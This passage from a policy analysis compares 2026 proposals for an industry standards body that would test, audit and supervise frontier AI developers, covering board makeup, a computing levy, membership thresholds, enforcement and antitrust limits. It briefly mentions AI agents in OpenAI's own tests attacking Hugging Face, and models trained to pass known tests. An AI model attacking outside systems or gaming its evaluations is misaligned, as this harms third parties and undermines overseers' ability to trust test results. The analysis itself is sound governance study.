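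Thomas noted that the forum lacked legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The Standards Authority would also start without any of these. Its advantage over the forum would be its more demanding tasks. According to 李, it would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, decide how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors.

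These tasks would fill gaps. Companies now decide for themselves which incidents to report, and nobody has set a standard for the auditors that six companies promised the White House they would hire. But someone who had worked with the forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies to respond to public worry. The British press bodies of 1953, 1963 and 1991 are reasons to take this criticism seriously.

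### Who would sit on the board

All the proposals mix outsiders with people from the industry, but they differ on which group would have the majority. The table compares their main features.

| Proposal in 2026 | Board | Who pays | Who must join | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | One seat per company, plus independent directors | AI companies | Large developers | A new federal agency |
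| Google, June | Independent directors and industry | Industry | Developers of frontier models | A federal agency |
| Hassabis, July | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | Nobody at first | The federal government |
| Thomas, July | Independent majority | Computing providers, through a levy | Developers above a threshold | A federal agency that can also write rules |
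| Standards Authority, September | Not settled | Not reported | Not settled | Nobody in government |

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) has the most detailed design, and it improves on the April version in several ways. The April version gave every member company a board seat. With 12 members, an independent majority would require at least 13 independent governors, and a board of 25 is too large to decide much. In the July version, the companies elect a smaller group of representatives, and independent governors outnumber them by two or three. FINRA's own board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

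A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry's governors and the existing independent ones, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Thomas wants this double approval so that the whole industry respects the people chosen, but the industry vote would let companies reject anyone likely to be strict. The Press Complaints Commission had a majority of independent members, yet all of them had to support self-regulation to be appointed. Limiting how many candidates the industry could reject would reduce this risk.

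The Standards Authority's working group has discussed well-known people for its senior posts, according to the unnamed sources. The candidates include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were on the list for scientific adviser. The group had not approached all the candidates, and some may no longer be under consideration.

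Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would not be independent under FINRA's definition, which rules out any material business relationship with a member. He could still advise the body, which needs people who understand the advanced models it tests. His OpenAI role would matter more if he also voted on cases involving the company. The companies have not yet said who would choose the board or whether they could dismiss it, and those rules would be better evidence of its independence than any of the names.

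### Who would pay

In an April article, Thomas proposed funding the body with fees from AI companies. By July, Thomas had replaced the fees with a levy on companies that sell computing power, who would pass it on to their customers. Everyone who runs AI on American computers would then contribute, including users of foreign models, and no single developer could threaten the budget by leaving.

Suppose a standards body employs 200 AI engineers. Thomas estimates that a good one costs about $1 million a year, so their pay would total $200 million. If three companies split that equally and one stopped paying, the body would have to find $67 million or lose a third of its engineers. Now suppose a levy on computing funds the body instead, and customers spend $400 billion a year on computing in the United States. A levy of 0.05% would raise the same $200 million. A developer responsible for a tenth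 of the spending would account for $20 million of that, and could withhold it only by no longer buying computing power.

The law would set an upper and a lower limit on the levy. The lower limit is the better safeguard, because it would prevent the kind of refusal to pay that stopped the auditors' Public Oversight Board from investigating large accounting firms in 2000. Some of the money would still come from the industry, since Google and Microsoft sell computing power and also develop models. But they would owe the levy by law, whereas members of the Standards Authority could presumably stop paying when they liked.

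One of the main arguments for an industry-funded body is that it could pay high salaries, while the government cannot easily match what AI companies pay. High salaries also create a risk, since people who move between the body and its members may go easy on a future employer. Thomas wants full-time staff who answer to the board, with company employees joining temporarily to help write technical rules. INPO, the American nuclear operators' body, also relies on borrowed staff, but its inspectors worry that an accident at another company's plant could damage their own employer. It is unclear whether AI companies fear one another's accidents as much.

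### Who would have to join

Any compulsory scheme has to define a frontier developer. Google and Thomas would both start with companies that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token of text (roughly a word or part of one). A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need

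6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

which is just over the line. The same model trained on 16 trillion tokens would need 9.6 × 10²⁵ and escape, though it would be almost as capable. A company could also train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers and get dangerous abilities for much less computation. Both proposals therefore treat the figure as temporary and want to replace it with a test of what models can do.

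Whoever designs that test also decides who joins. Thomas gives the job to the supervising agency, because existing members would have an incentive to draw the boundary in their own favor. Google would let either a government standards institute or the industry body design it, and Hassabis would leave it to the industry body. The Standards Authority's founders would set the test without any supervisor. According to 李, they expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, though stronger models could come under the standards later.

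Some people in the industry fear that the authority would shut out competitors. The bigger risk is that three companies could write tests that suit the way they build and sell models. The cost of compliance is a smaller concern. Companies already spend billions of dollars training frontier models, so the price of an audit would hardly stop them, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities whose models are below the threshold.

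Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially hard for such a body to cover. Their developers may have no American business to protect, and cannot recall a copy once someone has it. Thomas would instead regulate the companies that run the models for customers. The supervising agency would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those it had cleared. Companies could use only registered models and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that determined individuals would get around the rules, but expects the rules to work better for businesses, which account for most use.

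Foreign companies would have to meet the same standards without having a vote on them. This is ordinary practice, but it may make other countries less willing to accept the results. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) discusses a related proposal that AI executives made to government leaders in June, and recommends including governments and civil society in the process. No such body would have authority over a model that a foreign government built for its own armed forces.

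### Who would test the models

Hassabis wants the body to test models itself, together with federal agencies and national laboratories. It would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually keep some of them secret from the companies, so that they could not train models to pass. Under his proposal, companies would share models "up to 30 days before release". That sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could hand over a model the day before release and still comply. A minimum would need to be long enough for the testers to finish and for the company to fix what they found.

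Testing before release also misses dangers inside companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were running in OpenAI's own tests. Thomas would have the body cover models that developers use only internally, and its staff would examine how a company chooses data, trains models and monitors them after release. This is far more intrusive than Hassabis's plan, but it addresses the dangers better.

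Google proposes something lighter for the first stage. Each company would hire its own auditor to check once a year whether it had followed its published safety framework. Google adds three protections for the companies:

- Auditors would see a fixed set of documents, such as the summaries that companies publish with their models.
- A company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report.
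- The final report would go to the FARO in confidence.

Each protection has a reasonable purpose. Audit reports may contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses an attacker could use, and an auditor can make mistakes that the company can correct. But together the protections would give the public little reason to trust the result. An auditor who sees only a fixed set of documents would probably not find emails like those in which OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed safety warnings. The public would learn neither what the auditor found nor what the company changed before the report became final.

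The FARO could keep the technical details secret and still publish a verdict, the number of serious findings and how long the company took to fix them. It could also choose the auditors and have someone re-check their work, as in the Gujarat experiment. Under Google's plan, the industry would pay for the FARO collectively, so paying for audits the same way would require only a small change.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs the safety organisation LawZero, wants independent auditors to check whether companies meet the body's standards, according to Kahn. The Standards Authority plans to certify auditors, which would keep out the least competent. But Arthur Andersen's accountants also had professional qualifications, and certification alone would not stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor.

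The working group had not decided by late September whether the Standards Authority would run any tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some members doubted it had enough resources. If the authority only certifies other testers, it will need to re-check a sample of their work to know whether they test properly.

### What happens to a company that fails

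Thomas considers enforcement the least developed part of the proposals, and details that have emerged since do not change this. Hassabis would eventually bar failing models from the American market, but does not say who would decide disputed cases. Stan reports that the Standards Authority's enforcement powers have not been set out.

In Thomas's July design, the body would order lighter measures, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a company that keeps breaking rules. These are the middle steps of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which the British press bodies never had. The government agency would impose large fines and suspend models already in use. A company could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency, and then to a federal court.

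Thomas also wants each developer to appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body before they could approve a model's tests. The officers would form a committee across companies with direct access to the board. They could lose their licence for approving a bad test, but could still use it at another employer if they resigned over a bad decision. This may be the most promising idea in the article, because staff are often the first to know of a danger. It would help less if all the companies refused to hire officers known for objecting.

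The Standards Authority could order similar measures if its members signed contracts, as British publishers did with IPSO. But a large member might leave rather than comply. FINRA can expel one of its 3,200 firms without endangering itself, whereas the Standards Authority might lose a third of its founders in one decision. Large customers, including the federal government, could make leaving more expensive by buying AI only from certified companies, much as chemical manufacturers made their distributors accept inspections.

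### Who could overrule the body

A self-regulatory body has little reason to keep improving its rules. Thomas expects it to write one set that satisfies the law and then stop, unless someone else might write the next set. American regulators have two partial remedies. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard on a particular subject, but Thomas says the regulator cannot punish a poor response. The SEC can add or delete rules at any body it supervises.

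Thomas combines the two. The agency would ask the body for a rule by a deadline and impose its own rule if the body's answer was inadequate. As in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, the threat could work even if the agency seldom used it. Thomas adds safeguards against political misuse, including limits on the subjects the agency could cover, public comment and court review.

The threat depends on an agency able to carry it out. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the leaders of nearly every federal agency at will. Thomas wants to build the supervisor from part of CAISI, which has the technical knowledge. But CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and according to Kahn the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. An agency that changes leaders so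 often would struggle to supervise companies with far more money and staff.

Thomas sees this as a reason to give the body an independent board, whose members the president could not remove. That protects the rules from a hostile president but does not help if the president has no interest in them. Nobody would then make the body do its job, and it would be in much the same position as the Standards Authority.

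### A voluntary phase with no end

Bengio said he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one. Hassabis writes in his essay that the change could come quickly once the tests have been shown to be effective and robust. He does not say who would decide this, and the companies that would face compulsory tests would help to develop them.

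The tests are immature, which is a good reply to part of Bengio's objection, because a law that made today's versions compulsory could force companies to prepare for the wrong dangers. This affects what a law should contain, but Congress could still set a date. It could make review compulsory after 18 months unless it voted for a delay, and leave the supervisor to update the tests. The requirement would then take effect if Congress did nothing. In Britain, section 40 needed an order from ministers to take effect, and they blocked it by never signing one.

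To give companies some reason to cooperate in the meantime, Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers. Federal agencies could then buy only from companies that followed the agreement's standards. This would need no new law, but a future president could abandon it just as easily.

### Meta's opposition

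Meta is the largest developer whose leader has reportedly opposed the plan. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. According to 李, the draft order stalled because Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan says it stalled because it lacked support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true, since the two men's objections could have led officials to withdraw their support.

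The role of private lobbying is disputed. The president had refused to sign an earlier order on AI in May, and The Washington Post attributed his decision to calls from Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk denied this and that Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision. The draft order had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, but Sacks reportedly worried that a voluntary review could later become mandatory, an outcome Bengio wanted.

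Meta's absence would weaken the Standards Authority, because the body would not bind one of the companies with the most money to train new models. Three careful companies might also lose business to a rival that could release models without waiting for tests. However, Meta signed the White House accord two weeks after the reports about Zuckerberg, and all the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Meta may object mainly to a body that its rivals designed, or to one that could become a regulator. If so, a fair election for the industry's board seats might persuade it to join, but a threat from competitors would not.

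### Limits on private rule-making

American courts limit how far Congress can hand its powers to private organisations. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can help write binding rules only if a government agency keeps control of them. Thomas concludes that an agency would have to approve every rule of a supervised AI body, and that some courts may also require that the agency be able to change the rules.

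Horse racing's private safety authority ran into legal trouble because the agency overseeing it had too little power. Congress created the authority in 2020 to write national safety rules for the sport. In November 2022 a federal appeals court ruled the law unconstitutional because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the authority's rules but not properly revise them. Congress gave the commission that power before the end of the year. In 2024 the same court objected to the authority's power to enforce the rules, but the Supreme Court later told the appeals court to reconsider. A private AI body that could suspend a model worth billions of dollars would face similar legal challenges.

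A court would have less reason to apply the doctrine to the Standards Authority, because a voluntary body makes no law and its rules would bind only companies that agreed to them. The founders can therefore start sooner than Congress could, but they cannot make Meta, a Chinese developer or a departing member comply. If they want compulsory powers later, they will need the government agency that the current plan leaves out.

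### Antitrust law and the September lawsuit

Competitors who agree to restrict what they sell may break antitrust law even if they have good reasons. Courts usually weigh the benefits of common technical standards against the harm to competition, so an agreement on how to test for dangerous abilities should carry fairly little legal risk. An agreement to delay new models is riskier because it resembles a cartel that limits supply. Hassabis's body might arrange both kinds of agreement, since he would let it coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

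On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* says that Amodei had called for the slowdown in an essay the previous weekend and that other developers backed him.

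The subscribers have a hard case to make, because people can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it. Joint work on a standards body would give the subscribers more evidence if the companies then delayed their models at the same time. Even a weak case can make lawyers cautious, so the founders may avoid strict penalties or any discussion of release dates. The founders of a self-regulatory body can therefore have an honest legal reason for making it weak, which outsiders will find hard to tell from reluctance.

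Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Published guidance from regulators, a smaller step than a waiver, would reassure companies about testing and incident reports but would not stop private customers from suing.

Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for safety coordination under government supervision. FINRA's members can set common standards of conduct because Congress built the system into law and gave the SEC control over it. The Standards Authority has no such protection. Supervision would restrain its founders, but it would also help them if they eventually want to coordinate a slowdown, the measure they say might matter most in an emergency.

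### Independent standards and pooled fees

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants to keep both companies and politicians from setting the rules for AI. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) proposes an independent board to write standards and auditors to check them. His model is international accounting. Accountants' own organisations founded a standards committee in 1973, which he describes as a club for its first 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until the committee changed. In 2001 its board became independent of the profession, and board members gave up their jobs at accounting firms and took salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments of the people who govern the foundation, but they do not write the standards.

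More than 140 jurisdictions now require those accounting standards, a better record than most self-regulatory bodies have. But the SEC's refusal was a large part of the reason, and no regulator has yet made a comparable demand of AI companies. Good standards are also not enough without good auditors. The United States already had an independent accounting standards board when Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and Congress still had to create a public body to inspect auditors.

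A pooled assessment fund addresses that second problem. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an administrator with no ties to them would choose each assessor and pay a fixed fee. The fund would need no industry board and could begin as a contract between a few companies. The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified assessors. If only three or four organisations can examine an advanced model, the administrator has little choice about whom to send, and assessors who want access to the next model may still avoid offending its developer. The fund would therefore have to pay to train more assessors, and companies would have to give up the right to refuse an assessor.

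### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Another approach is for the government to license private verifiers. A California bill, SB-813, would create a state commission to set standards for them. A company that passed a verifier's checks would get some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objected in April that the commission might lack the necessary knowledge because companies would have no direct role in setting the standards. Thomas also objected that careless developers could choose not to take part.

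The first objection is weaker than the second. The Leveson Inquiry wanted editors to advise on the press code but not control it, and the commission could likewise consult companies without giving them votes. The voluntary design is a real weakness, though legal protection may be worth a lot to a company facing lawsuits over its agents' conduct. That protection might also make it harder for victims to sue when a verifier has made a mistake.

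Some proposals would let several private bodies compete for members and let the government withdraw its approval from any of them. In one version, every member of a body could lose its legal protection if one company had a serious lapse. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid careless ones, as nuclear operators do. But members would also want to hide lapses, for the same reason that Núñez's self-regulatory bodies hide fraud. A fair version would have to punish a body less when it reported its own member.

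Insurers could also push AI companies to be safer by charging careless ones more. Thomas credits cybersecurity insurers with getting customers to adopt basic precautions such as a second login step, but they did so only after decades of failure, and mostly by requiring practices that experts already knew were good. Nobody has a comparable list of good practices for advanced AI, and insurers have no record of AI disasters on which to base their prices.

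Insurance also would not cover the largest possible losses. American nuclear insurers offer policies of only about $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and the government arranges further cover above that. An AI company that caused a far larger disaster would go bankrupt, so neither it nor its insurer would pay for all the harm. Insurance may work better alongside a standards body than in place of one, as it does in the nuclear industry, where INPO's grades affect operators' premiums.

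### A direct regulator

The simplest alternative is a government agency that writes and enforces the rules itself. Thomas admits that Congress could give such an agency every advantage of a self-regulatory body, including industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures. He argues that Congress never does this for such an agency but has done it repeatedly for bodies that industries run.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is nearly a counterexample to his claim. Compulsory fees let it pay more than the civil service does, and audit firms neither fund it nor elect its board. Google lists it among industry-backed regulators, but Congress created it because the industry-backed system before it had failed. A similar body for AI could hire expensive engineers without giving their former employers seats on its board.

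Such a board would still answer to an agency that the president controls, which is Gadinis's main objection. A 2025 Washington Examiner article raised the opposite concern, that self-regulatory bodies use public powers without being accountable to voters. Leaving companies in control would remove neither danger, because they would decide how strictly to apply their own rules when those rules burden them most. Congress can reduce the political danger with fixed budgets, published reasons for decisions and appeals to a court. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could adopt most of those safeguards without Congress, and the founding rules they choose will show how much control they are willing to give up.
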